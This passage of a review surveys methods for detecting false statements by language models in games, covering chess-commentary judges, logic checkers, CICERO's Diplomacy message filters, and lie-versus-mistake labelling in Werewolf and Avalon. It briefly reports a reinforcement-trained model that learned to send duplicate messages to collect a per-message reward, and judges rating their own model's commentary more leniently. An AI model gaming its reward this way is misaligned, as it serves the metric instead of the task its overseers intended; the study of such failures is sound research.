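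Hebbar and colleagues sort the errors into five categories: board comprehension, legality, quality evaluation, tactical reasoning, and other. Board comprehension covers misplaced pieces and blocked lines, which are state errors. Legality covers proposed moves that cannot be played. Tactical errors include threats that do not exist and "forced" replies that the opponent can safely avoid, so most of them are prediction errors.

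The two Qwen models mostly made board and legality errors. They ran with reasoning turned off because, with it on, they usually hit the output limit before writing any commentary. In one trial, Qwen3-32B reached the limit while still trying to count the squares in the FEN row `r2q1rk1`. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely misread the board, but without tools they lost track of it several moves into a variation. Tools removed most of the simple errors, and the remaining errors were mainly tactical.

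One reason is that the models call the tools before they write. A model might look up the best move and the material balance, then add a sentence about a threat it never checked. It also has to interpret the engine's output. Stockfish may rate a move half a pawn better than another, but its output doesn't explain why, so the model has to supply an explanation.

Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in an earlier study, *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, in which five experienced players rated comments on 50 moves. When GPT-4o wrote without help, the rate of references to illegal moves or missing pieces was 46%. It fell to 28% when the prompt included an engine's evaluation, and to 20% when the prompt also named the concepts most relevant to the move, such as king safety. The rate of wrong verdicts on the move or position stayed at about a third throughout.

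Models also lose information when they turn engine output into prose. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, gave a model a tree of Stockfish's best moves in a chess puzzle, with up to three opposing replies at each step. The model described the strategy in words, and a second model tried to follow the description while solving the puzzle. The descriptions improved the second model's play, but giving it the raw tree usually helped more.

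To test a description, Cui and colleagues try several opponent replies and continue with the one the player handles worst. This can expose a description that covers the main line but omits a dangerous alternative. A claim-by-claim check would miss the omission because it only checks claims that are in the description.

The engine's text output is a summary of what it computes. In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a model that could consult an engine. Both received the engine's top moves and evaluations as text, and one also received 32 vectors computed from its internal state. The version with the vectors did better on all six tasks, including writing commentary. But people can't read the vectors, so if this model writes a false sentence, it is harder to tell whether the engine's information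 caused the error.

### Judges that cannot query the board

Hebbar and colleagues compare ACT-Eval with GCC-Eval, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2024. GCC-Eval gives a language model the commentary and some engine output, but no way to query the board. In one example, GCC-Eval gave a commentary 4.9 out of 5 even though two of its three main claims were false.

That score makes more sense given that GCC-Eval grades relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, but not correctness. A false statement can be relevant and well written. Kim and colleagues had people rate correctness separately, but a reader could still mistake a high GCC-Eval score for a sign of accuracy.

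GCC-Eval's relevance score is almost unrelated to accuracy within one model's output. ACT-Eval found that at least half of the sub-claims were false in 451 of 1,948 commentaries. GCC-Eval gave a relevance score of at least 4 to 96.9% of the commentaries among those 451 that GPT-5.4 wrote without tools, and to the same percentage of all commentaries that GPT-5.4 wrote without tools.

A fairer test of a judge without tools is to ask it directly whether a claim is true. Hebbar and colleagues did this with 29 claims that four human annotators had all confidently marked as false. GPT-5.4 caught 15 of these errors without tools (missing 48%) and 23 with them (missing 21%). The researchers conclude that tools account for most of the judge's ability to detect errors, but the judge caught about two-thirds as many using only its own knowledge of chess.

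The 21% miss rate is probably too low. The 29 errors come from a sample of 50 claims, and the researchers deliberately drew 35 of those claims from the ones ACT-Eval had rejected, so errors it had caught were overrepresented. If the sample had contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, with each group's error rate unchanged, the miss rate would have been about 38%.

### How well people agree with the verdicts

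The four annotators, all strong amateur players, judged the 50 claims without seeing ACT-Eval's verdicts. They agreed with 83% to 94% of its rejections but only 14% to 57% of its acceptances.

This result is good evidence that ACT-Eval misses errors, but weak evidence of how many. If these rates held for all of Gemini's commentary, fewer than half of its claims would be correct, compared with the reported 74.2%. But there were only 15 accepted claims, and the researchers counted a human verdict of "mostly correct" as incorrect to match ACT-Eval's strict rule.

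Hebbar and colleagues also report that ACT-Eval agreed with individual annotators 69% to 83% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other 73% to 91% of the time. These rates are limited evidence of ACT-Eval's accuracy because most of the sampled claims were false. A judge that rejected every claim would have agreed with at least one annotator more often than ACT-Eval did.

GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the writers, so the researchers repeated the evaluation with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Both judges ranked Gemini's commentary first, GPT-5.4's second and DeepSeek's third. The error rates were less consistent:

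| Writer, with tools | False sub-claims, GPT-5.4 as judge | False sub-claims, Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 9.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.3% | 15.3% |

Each judge found fewer errors in its own model's commentary than the other judge did, perhaps because it shared that model's misreadings. The ranking holds despite this, but a difference of a few points between two models could come from the choice of judge.

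### Where a false claim can slip through

The later stages work only from the sub-claims that the splitting stage produces. A commentary might first recommend capturing on d7, then add that after the reply Nh5, White can take a bishop on g6. If the splitter records only "After Nh5, White can take on g6", it loses the capture on d7, and the judge may test the claim in the wrong position. The instructions therefore require every sub-claim to include the full sequence of moves. They also require the splitter to drop remarks about history, the players' intentions and vague effects such as "creates pressure", so an invented story about a world champion would not reach the judge.

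A well-formed claim can still be unclear about whether it describes the position before or after the move. In that case, the judge is instructed to check both positions, so a false claim may pass because it is true of the other one. For example, after White's rook captures Black's last pawn on a5, "Black has a pawn" is false, but it was true before the move.

Claims about future moves are harder still. ACT-Eval's instructions tell the judge to accept a claimed threat if the threatened move is legal, even if it would win nothing. One of the paper's own examples shows the cost of this rule. Black, whose pieces are in small letters, is about to move the queen from f4 to h4 with check:

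```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  p n . . Q . . .
6  . p . p . . p k
5  . . p P . . r p
4  P . P . . q . .
3  . N P . . . . .
2  . . . . . . B .
1  . . R . . . . K
   a b c d e f g h
```

White's best reply is to move the king to g1. Black's rook then captures the bishop on g2 with check, which opens the diagonal from h4 to e7 and wins White's queen. Hebbar and colleagues present two commentaries on this position and report that both passed the factual check but only one included the winning idea. According to the other, Black has "threats like Qh2+" after the king goes to g1. That move is legal but loses Black's queen, because no black piece defends h2 and White's king can take the queen there.

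If a commentary describes a plan for one side, such as Black playing g5 and then g4, the tool fills in the opponent's reply by trying up to three legal moves at random. If only one of thirty legal replies stops the plan, three random ones will miss it 90% of the time. For claims that a move is forced, the judge is instructed to compare engine evaluations instead. This is a much better test, but the judge has to recognize that the claim calls for it.

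The judge can also misread a correct answer from its tools. GPT-5.4 and Gemini both received correct information when they checked one commentary's claim that White could not prevent Black's knight from reaching b4. GPT-5.4 tried several White replies and found that the knight could still go there after each one, which supports the claim, yet it marked the claim false. Gemini tested a pawn move that would guard b4, found that it badly weakened White's position, and accepted the claim.

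A program can avoid much of this ambiguity when the model writes its prediction as a list of moves. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) asked models for their best move and the line of play that should follow. They counted a move as a mistake if it reduced the player's expected win rate by at least 10% compared with Stockfish's choice. In 1,000 positions from ordinary games, 61.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's lines and 63.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's contained no mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's first move was sound in 86.8% of the positions, so about two-thirds of its faulty lines went wrong only after the first move. The surrounding prose needs a separate check. Bhaskar and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, and it gave its own explanations the highest score for use of chess concepts.

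### Logic queries about simple games

An earlier system gave the language model less freedom in choosing queries. *Towards Logically Sound Natural Language Reasoning with Logic-Enhanced Language Model Agents* (Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi, 2024) presented LELMA, which checks reasoning about three small games. One is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the paper's version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

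In LELMA, one model, the Reasoner, chooses an action and explains why. A second, the Translator, turns statements in the explanation into queries from a fixed set of templates. A solver written in the logic programming language Prolog evaluates the queries using the rules of the game. If the Reasoner writes that a payoff of 3 is higher than 5, the Translator produces `higher(3,5)`, which fails. LELMA then sends the Reasoner a correction stating that 3 is lower than 5 and prompts it to reconsider, allowing up to five attempts. The Reasoner may keep its original answer, in case the Translator misread the explanation.

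People compared LELMA's verdicts with their own on 90 explanations by GPT-4o. LELMA caught 61 of the 70 that contained an error and wrongly flagged five of the 20 correct ones, for an accuracy of 84%. On explanations by the weaker Gemini 1.0 Pro, it was 86% accurate.

With feedback, the share of correct explanations rose from 22% to 78% for GPT-4o, but only from 19% to 37% for Gemini. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o's cooperation rate fell from 97% in its first attempts to 23% in its final ones, so its initial cooperation seems to have depended largely on misread payoffs. The experiment did not include a group that tried again without feedback, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts.

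A 2025 revision of the paper adds a test of language models that judge explanations without a solver. Mensfelt and colleagues measured how well the models agreed with people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 0.16 on its own explanations and 0.04 on Gemini's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.30 on GPT-4o's explanations and 0.56 on Gemini's, but it still missed many of the errors in GPT-4o's.

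Fixed templates reduce the ways the Translator can go wrong, but they also limit what LELMA can check. The researchers chose the templates after looking at common errors, and none covered expected payoffs, so LELMA missed Gemini's mistakes in calculating them. ACT-Eval's larger set of tools covers many more kinds of claim but relies more on the judge to choose and combine the tools.

### True claims that explain nothing

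A commentary could pass every factual check by just listing where the pieces stand. ACT-Eval's recall metric penalizes such a commentary, but it requires an expert's annotation of the position and gives no credit for good ideas the expert didn't mention.

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) test explanations without expert notes. A model writes each explanation as a Python function that returns true or false for a position. The function should return true in positions that follow from the better of two moves and false in those that follow from the weaker one. It should also return false in near misses, where the player starts with the better move but later loses the advantage. The score is the function's lowest accuracy across the three groups.

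In one position, a model attributed Black's advantage to a pawn on d6. The pawn was there after the better move and not after the weaker one, but it was also there in the near misses, so it did not account for the advantage. Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1% when asked directly for explanations, but reached 29.6% when it first built a collection of general patterns by testing its guesses on 200,000 positions. Across all the models tested, fifteen titled players preferred this method's explanations 59.9% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, 48.5% to 70.9%, includes 50%, so the evidence that people find them better is still thin.

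An explanation can also be true and instructive but have little to do with the model's choice of move. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) removed all mentions of moves from GPT-4.1-mini's explanations of endgame puzzles, then gave Llama 3.3 70B each position with the edited text and had it guess the move GPT-4.1-mini had chosen. Llama guessed correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 4.7% from the position alone and 68.0% with the unedited text.

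## Filtering messages with learned classifiers in Diplomacy

Most factual claims in chess commentary are about pieces and moves, so a model can turn them into queries for a chess program. Negotiation in the board game Diplomacy is harder to check this way. The state of the game is as exact as in chess, but players ask questions, make offers and threats, and allude to plans that both sides already know, so much of what they say about the game is only implied. Researchers at Meta therefore trained classifiers on examples of good and bad messages to do the checking.

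### The game

Seven players each control a European power, such as France or Turkey, and fight over a map with 75 regions. Thirty-four of the regions are supply centers, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Each player has armies and fleets. On a movement turn, a player orders each unit to hold, move to an adjacent region, support another unit, or (for fleets) carry an army across water.

All orders take effect at the same time. If Italy's army in Venice attacks an Austrian fleet in Trieste, the two sides are equal and neither unit moves. If an army in Tyrolia supports the attack, Italy has two units against one, and the fleet has to retreat. A player can rarely gather enough support alone, so progress usually depends on help from other players' units.

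Players negotiate privately in pairs before writing their orders, and their agreements are not binding. A rules engine can check whether an order is legal and compute the next board from everyone's orders, but it cannot interpret the messages.

### What counts as nonsense

Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *AUTOREPLY*, had experienced players label messages that dialogue models had written in games against each other. They used "nonsense" for any mistake and distinguished several types:

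| Type | Message | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong justification | Germany tells England it will move a fleet to Helgoland Bight "so that i can take belgium" | The move does not help to take Belgium |
| Impossible order for the listener | Russia asks Germany, "Are you moving in from Norway or the Barents Sea?" | Germany has no unit in the Barents Sea |
| Impossible order for the speaker | England offers Germany "support in to sweden from norway" | England cannot support this move |
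| Contradiction of the board | Russia scolds Italy for not having "taken Marseilles when you had the chance" | Marseilles already belongs to Italy |
| General nonsense | Austria apologizes to Italy because "the webpage keeps sending duplicate messages" | Austria sent no duplicates |

An engine has the facts it would need to reject the question about the Barents Sea, the offer of support and the remark about Marseilles, but the claim to check is hard to find. Russia's question presupposes, without stating, that there is a German unit in the Barents Sea, much as a command to click a missing "Submit" button presupposes the button. The remark to Italy is false only because it implies that Italy does not hold Marseilles. Germany's justification is even harder to check, since no rule defines what it means for a move to help.

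Some researchers have tried to translate messages into formal orders, which a program can then compare with the game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes a parser of this kind that sometimes "hallucinates and extracts invalid moves", so a truthful message can look like a broken commitment. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) translates only messages in which one player explicitly asks another for a specific order. This makes translation easier but leaves out remarks like the one about Marseilles.

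### Messages built around a plan

In December 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, presented CICERO, which negotiated with people in an online league. Its language model has 2.7 billion parameters, which is very small by today's standards, and the researchers trained it on nearly 13 million messages from human games. They did not let it decide what to propose. CICERO produces a message in four steps:

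1. A planning module predicts what every player will do, based on the board and the conversations, and chooses CICERO's own orders.
2. From the orders that the recipient might plausibly give, the module picks the ones that would help CICERO most. The two sets of orders together are the *intent* of the message.
3. The language model writes a message based on the conversation, the board, recent orders and the intent. If CICERO intends to enter Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the message might be "Could you support me into BUL in return?"
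4. A series of filters accepts or rejects the message.

CICERO plans again whenever it sends or receives a message. The intent contains only legal orders, so the language model mostly has to put a legal plan into words and needs to know much less about the rules.

To train the language model this way, Bakhtin and colleagues needed an intent for every human message. They had another model predict both players' orders from the conversation up to that message, as if the two had just agreed. To suggest the agreement, they added invented messages in which each player told the other, "I've entered those orders." The players' actual orders would have been poor labels because people lie and change their minds. On a small test set, the predicted orders matched the content of the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

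Two expert players then rated messages from three versions of the model in 126 situations, before any filtering:

| What the model received | Consistent with the state | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and game state | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, game state and intent (CICERO) | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

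Giving the model the game state improved its accuracy about the board the most, raising the number of messages consistent with the board from 78 to 106. Adding intents raised it only to 110, a gain that could be chance. Intents did more to keep the model to its plan, raising the number of messages consistent with the plan from 105 to 117. The ratings are therefore good evidence that a model needs to see the board to talk about it accurately, but weak evidence that intents prevent false statements about it. Impossible orders, where intents should help most, were also not rated separately.

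The raters co-wrote the paper and had picked the situations because they were interesting, but they did not know which model had written each message. Sixteen of the 126 messages from the full model still contradicted the game state. CICERO sent about 130 messages per game, so if these situations were typical, it would have made around 17 such errors per game without filters.

### Sixteen classifiers

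The main filter consists of 16 classifiers, each of which estimates the probability that a message is nonsense. Training them required a large supply of bad messages, and the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) explains how the researchers produced them from real ones:

- **Swapped names.** A program replaced a power or place with another, so that "Move to Paris this turn" became "Move to Picardy this turn".
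- **Missing context.** The message stayed the same, but the program deleted one to three earlier messages, so that it no longer followed from the conversation.
- **Refilled gaps.** The program blanked out half the words of a message, and a model that saw neither the board nor the conversation filled them in. The researchers trained special versions of this model on messages with numbers and on messages with words like "can't", because CICERO often miscounted units and mishandled negation.
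- **Uninformed messages.** A model that saw only a short piece of the conversation and no board wrote a whole new message.
- **Uninformed reasons.** The same model completed openings such as "I moved to the English Channel because".

These methods can produce millions of examples without human labeling, but the labels are only roughly right. An army in Brest can move to Paris or to Picardy, so the message with the swapped name may still be sensible. The human messages used as good examples also contain mistakes and lies. The classifiers learn to tell human messages from altered ones, which only approximates telling true statements from false ones.

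Each of the 16 classifiers has its own threshold, and a message fails if any classifier's score exceeds it. The researchers set the thresholds using 1,448 messages that experts had labeled. On a separate set of 362 messages, the filter caught about 80 of the 96 nonsensical ones (83%).

Bakhtin and colleagues write that the filter catches most nonsense with minimal impact on the complexity of the messages, but it also rejects many sensible messages. It rejected 915 of the 1,448 messages (63.2%), including 314 of the 348 nonsensical ones (90.2%) and 601 of the 1,100 sensible ones (more than half).

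A dialogue system can tolerate a high rejection rate because it can write another message. If the filter rejected about 63% of messages, CICERO would need 2.7 attempts on average to produce one that passed. In its tournament games, the filter rejected 53%. In the labeled set, 24% of messages were nonsense before filtering, compared with 6% of those that passed. The 6% figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the filter's thresholds using the same messages.

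The greater danger is that a strict filter favors empty messages, because a message like "ok" is almost never wrong. To check for this, the researchers compared message lengths. Filtering shortened the median message by 7.3%, but by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters, so the filter did not just remove detailed messages. A simpler filter, which rejected messages containing any word to which the language model assigned a low probability, reduced length and detail much more.

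Like human players, CICERO had learned to chat about time zones, earlier games and problems with the website, but it had no information about these topics. The researchers blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone", "previous game" and "internet". This method is crude, but a classifier could not have checked such claims against the board either.

### Comparing a message with the plan

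CICERO's language model sometimes generates messages that contradict the intent they are supposed to express. For example, CICERO might plan to move its fleet from London to the North Sea but generate a message saying that the fleet will stay in London. To catch such messages, CICERO uses a model that predicts a player's orders from the conversation. It computes the probability of the planned move before and after adding the message, and rejects the message if the probability falls by more than 0.005.

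Bakhtin and colleagues tested this filter on 1,013 messages from an earlier version of CICERO. It caught 65% of the mismatches and removed 24% of the messages. According to the supplement, only 20 messages contradicted their intent, so the filter caught 13 of them and also rejected about 238 others. A Diplomacy expert who examined five games that CICERO played against itself agreed that most of the rejected messages were not clear contradictions. The expert still thought the filter improved the conversation, because many of the rejected messages were poor or "generic waffle".

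This filter checks a message against CICERO's plan but not against the board, so it would accept a false statement about Marseilles as long as the statement did not make the planned move less likely. A message that passes can also become a broken promise if CICERO later changes its plan.

Another filter screens messages for their strategic effect. In sensitive situations, CICERO generates eight messages, estimates how each would affect the recipient's orders, and discards the three that would be worst for CICERO. This mainly stops it from revealing an attack to the victim, so a message can be rejected for being too informative.

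CICERO scored 25.8% on average over 40 league games, more than double its opponents' 12.4%, and finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. These results are weak evidence of how accurate its messages were. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* attributes its wins more to strategy than to communication. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that some messages with errors about the game got through the filters. They suggest that opponents did not become suspicious because negotiation lasted only five minutes per turn and people make similar mistakes.

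### Predicting the objection

Shi and colleagues, several of whom also worked on CICERO, tried to detect nonsense without a separate classifier. If a player proposes an impossible move, the other player is likely to answer "I can't do that". A dialogue model trained on human games has seen many such exchanges, so it should assign this reply a higher probability after an impossible proposal than after a sensible one. For a message *x* and a test reply *r*, the method flags the message when

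P(*r* | *x*) > *t*,

where *t* is a threshold for that reply. The model never has to send the reply. CICERO's developers had used the same trick to find lies in their training data, by estimating how likely the other player was to write something like "you lied to me last turn" on the next turn.

The researchers first wrote 14 test replies by hand, such as "I don't have any units to do that". AutoReply finds such replies automatically. It builds each reply from up to six word fragments, adding one at a time. At each step it keeps the partial replies that are likely under the model after at least 19 of the 561 nonsensical training messages, and drops those that are nearly as likely after good messages. From "I can't", for example, it continues to "I can't do" and "I can't move", but drops "I can't trust" because it does not separate bad messages from good ones well enough.

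The threshold for each reply is the highest probability it reaches after any of the good messages used for comparison, so no single reply can wrongly flag one of those messages. A new message counts as nonsense if enough replies exceed their thresholds.

Shi and colleagues compared this with a conventional classifier trained on the same labeled messages. The test set had 588 messages, of which 70 were nonsense. The classifier had a recall of 72.9%, so it caught 51 of the 70. Its precision was 25.2%, so these 51 were about a quarter of everything it flagged, which comes to 202 messages. The other 151 were good. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table, which also includes CICERO's filters:

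| Filter | Messages | Bad messages | Bad ones caught | Good ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional classifier | 588 | 70 | 51 | 151 of 518 |
| AutoReply, 2,805 replies | 588 | 70 | 36 | 89 of 518 |
| 14 handwritten replies | 588 | 70 | 26 | 102 of 518 |
| CICERO's 16 classifiers, on the tuning set | 1,448 | 348 | 314 | 601 of 1,100 |
| CICERO's intent filter | 1,013 | 20 | 13 | about 238 of 993 |

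The three datasets differ, so the table can't be used to rank CICERO's filters against the others. On the shared test set, AutoReply caught fewer bad messages than the classifier but also rejected fewer good ones. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were almost equal (36.9 and 37.5).

Three false alarms per catch may be acceptable for a system that can write another message, since they waste some computing time and perhaps discard some interesting messages. But the classifier would be almost useless to a researcher measuring how often a model hallucinates, because it would report 202 nonsensical messages when there are 70.

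The results are most disappointing for impossible orders, which a rules engine would catch with certainty if somebody wrote the order out. The test set had 14 of them. AutoReply caught three and wrongly flagged five good messages, while the classifier caught nine and wrongly flagged 80. Shi and colleagues conclude that AutoReply does better here, which is true by F1, even though it caught fewer of the errors.

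Learned filters can also pick up patterns that have nothing to do with truth. When the researchers gave AutoReply only 50 good messages for comparison, it selected the reply "thanks turkey" as a sign of nonsense, because many of the nonsensical messages were addressed to Turkey and none of the good ones were. An engine would not make this kind of mistake. AutoReply also required a lot of computation, since the search for replies took about a day on 200 graphics processors.

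### Unmodified models, unchecked messages

CICERO needed special training to play Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harness that lets ordinary language models play with full negotiation and no extra training. The harness describes the board in text, including each unit's neighbors and the nearest enemies. In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model.

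The engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders, a high error rate for models that have a list of possible orders in the prompt. After an invalid order, the harness prompts the model again, and if that fails, the unit holds. Duffy and colleagues say that the prompt lists all legal moves, but according to the instructions they print, the list omits support for other players' units, and the model must work out these orders itself. These are the orders that players negotiate about. The researchers report that models rarely gave support orders and often got them wrong.

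Most models gave more invalid orders as they gained units, but the number hardly changed for OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro. Duffy and colleagues also found that Devstral-Small's orders succeeded more often when the prompt left out the history of past orders. With the history included, the model had tended to follow its earlier orders even though the board had changed.

The harness checks messages much less than orders. It limits their number and requires a fixed format that names the recipient, but Duffy and colleagues describe no check of the content against the board. In one game, the harness delivered a message in which Kimi-K2, playing France, complained to Italy that "A TYR and A VEN stare at Munich", meaning the Italian armies in Tyrolia and Venice. Tyrolia borders Munich, but Venice does not. CICERO's classifiers might have rejected the message, though a person might accept it as a figure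 of speech.

A false message can also have an effect after the conversation ends. After each round of negotiation, the model summarizes its agreements and intentions, and the prompt includes a warning that it will not see the full log when it writes its orders. If the model believes another player's false statement, that statement can enter the summary and affect its orders, much like the imagined tea in Gemini's notes on *Pokémon*.

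Later work with Diplomacy messages has mostly measured other things. Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o judge afterwards whether players kept their promises. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to label tactics such as apologies, compliments and reasoning. A message labelled as reasoning can still refer to a fleet that does not exist.

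In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a large Qwen model in the same harness. The model earned 1 point for each supply center it gained and 0.02 for each message it sent during a movement phase, and lost 0.1 for a malformed command. The reward did not depend on whether messages were true. The model learned to send duplicate messages, which CICERO's filters would have blocked. It also began writing duplicate diary entries, although these earned nothing.

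A current language model could probably catch many of the errors in Shi and colleagues' table, especially if it could query the engine as the judges of chess commentary do, but it would still need the engine. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, gave GPT-6-Sol the board and every player's orders and asked for the next board. The model got the whole board right on 40.5% of turns overall, but on only 10.1% of movement turns, where orders collide. It placed most units correctly, but assuming that every order succeeds gave the right board more often overall (51.1%). The rules engine exactly reproduced 99.7% of 33,279 recorded games.

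Game designers can also reduce how much depends on free text. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player strategy game for language models, players can send each other any message, but only a proposal in a fixed format is binding. If both sides accept a ceasefire in this format, the program rejects attacks for three turns. Messages may still contain false statements about the board, but players don't have to rely on them to know whether a ceasefire is in force.

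## Telling a mistake from a lie

A Diplomacy player who plans to attack a neighbor may promise to stay away. A program that compares the promise with the player's orders will find a mismatch, but the mismatch may be good play. In games that involve bluffing, a false statement therefore does not by itself show that the speaker made a mistake. Telling a mistake from a lie also requires knowing what the speaker had seen when making the statement, and it often helps to know what the speaker did afterwards.

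### What the speaker had seen

Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, wrote detailed rules for telling a mistake from a lie to label 2,360 statements by people playing *One Night Ultimate Werewolf*. Each player in the game receives a secret role card. During a "night" phase, some players look at or swap cards, and players are not told if someone else has swapped theirs. Everyone then discusses who might hold a Werewolf card and votes on whom to execute.

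Kang and colleagues compare each statement with the speaker's private knowledge at that moment. They label the statement TRUE if it follows from that knowledge, FALSE if it contradicts that knowledge, and NEUTRAL if it does neither.

Suppose Ana is dealt a Villager card and Ben a Werewolf card. The Seer, who may look at one card, looks at Ana's. The Troublemaker then swaps Ana's and Ben's cards without looking at either, so Ana now holds the Werewolf card. Carl, another Villager, has seen only his own card.

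| Statement | In the reference world | What the speaker saw | Label | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seer: "I saw a Villager card in front of Ana" | True | Supports it | TRUE | Honest report, although the card has since moved |
| Seer: "Ana is a Villager" | False | Supports it | TRUE | Honest mistake from outdated information |
| Ben: "I am a Villager" | True | Contradicts it | FALSE | Attempted lie that happens to be true |
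| Carl: "Ana is a Werewolf" | True | Does not settle it | NEUTRAL | Lucky guess |
| Carl: "Ben is a Werewolf" | False | Does not settle it | NEUTRAL | Unlucky guess |
| Carl: "I am the Seer" | False | Contradicts it | FALSE | Lie, or a misreading of his own card |

Under the reference-world definition from the first section, the Seer's second statement is a hallucination and Ben's statement is not. Kang and colleagues label both statements the opposite way because their labels measure sincerity instead of truth.

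Their rules treat any statement that contradicts what the speaker knows as an active lie. That is reasonable for people, who seldom forget their own card, but less so for language models. A model may misread a card that is in its prompt, just as models given the whole chessboard still reported extra kings.

A model's later actions can help distinguish a mistake from a lie. If a model sees Ana's Werewolf card, announces that she is safe and then votes to execute her, it probably read the card correctly. A vote that fits the false statement is less informative, because a model that misread the card and a model that was lying carefully would both vote that way.

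Without the speaker's cards, the conversation gives only weak clues. Kang and colleagues asked 12 models to predict the labels from the rules, the conversation and, in some cases, images and sound. In recordings of novice players, GPT-4o got 74.0% of all labels right, while answering NEUTRAL every time would have scored 84.5%. GPT-4o got only 27.6% of the TRUE and FALSE labels right.

### Avalon and the public log

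Another approach is to check only the facts that every player can see. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, June 2025) does this with a simplified version of the game *Avalon*. Four Good players try to complete quests, and two Evil players, who know each other's roles, try to sabotage them. In each round, a leader proposes a party for the quest, and the players discuss and vote on the proposal. The party's members then vote in secret, and the quest fails if any of them votes to fail it.

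The checker, GPT-4.1, reads each message together with a log of the proposals, votes and quest results. It flags a message only if the log contradicts a factual claim in it, so it does not flag guesses, opinions or ambiguous statements. In one example, a player called Kira argues against Jane by writing "last round was a fail with her in". The failed party consisted of Paul and Sam, so the checker flags the message.

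This rule suits a game of bluff. Anyone can expose a lie about who went on the first quest, so even an Evil player would seldom gain from telling one. Lies about hidden roles are more useful, and the rule doesn't cover them. Rahimirad and colleagues also counted only messages from Good players, who have no secret to protect in this version. A contradiction is therefore much more likely to be a mistake than a lie.

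The comparison covers two kinds of agent. In GRAIL, a separate program uses past parties, votes and results to estimate how likely each player is to be Evil, and a language model mainly interprets the conversation and writes the messages. In the other agent, a reasoning model does everything itself. Each row covers 40 games.

| Agent and model | Messages | Flagged | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
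| GRAIL, Llama 3.1 405B | 1,121 | 103 | 9.2% |
| GRAIL, Llama 3.1 70B | 1,137 | 193 | 17.0% |
| GRAIL, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,094 | 278 | 25.4% |
| Reasoning agent, DeepSeek-R1 671B | 1,150 | 231 | 20.1% |
| Reasoning agent, DeepSeek-R1 70B | 857 | 176 | 20.5% |
| Reasoning agent, DeepSeek-R1 8B | 726 | 237 | 32.6% |

Rahimirad and colleagues credit GRAIL's lower rates to its hybrid design, but the two agents also used different models and prompts. GRAIL's prompt contained the current round's messages and a short list of past quests, while the reasoning agent's contained a detailed log of the game. At 70 billion parameters, the gap is only 3.6 percentage points, which could be chance.

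The checker is a language model, so it can also misread the log. The researchers tested it on 100 messages that people had labeled, and it agreed with 95 of the labels. Four of the five errors were false alarms. Its true accuracy may be somewhat lower, because the researchers tried several prompts and kept the one that did best on the labeled messages. False alarms matter more when the measured rate is low. If the checker wrongly flagged four of every hundred messages from the largest Llama model, false alarms would make up more than two-fifths of that model's measured rate of 9.2%.

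The checker probably also misses claims that can be proved false only by combining the log with the rules. Rahimirad and colleagues describe a five-player game with two Evil players in which a party of Alice and Bob fails and so does a party of Carol and Dave. Each failed party must contain an Evil player, so Eve must be Good. The two smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 did not work this out. If one of them wrote that Eve might be Evil, the checker would probably pass the message as speculation, although a short program could prove the claim wrong.

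### A suspect who is supposed to lie

The players in *Avalon* make up their own lies. In a detective story, the author can write the characters' lies in advance, so a checker can compare what the characters say with the lies they were given.

Rahmati and Zhao's *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (September 2026) describes a game they built around this idea. The player interrogates Adrian Gale, the suspect in a missing-person case, by typing questions. Llama 3.1 70B generates Gale's answers, and Gale is meant to deceive the player.

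Rahmati and Zhao count a false answer as a hallucination only if it breaks the authored story. These hallucinations include alibis that the author never wrote, invented people and places, contradictions of the setting, and answers in which Gale accepts something the player made up or stops behaving like a character. Harmless inventions, such as a childhood memory, do not count. Neither does a true fact revealed too early, which they treat as a pacing problem.

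In one session, Gale claimed he had stopped at a 24-hour depot around midnight. A real suspect might well say this, but the story has no depot and no evidence that could disprove the visit, so a player who followed up on the claim would find nothing.

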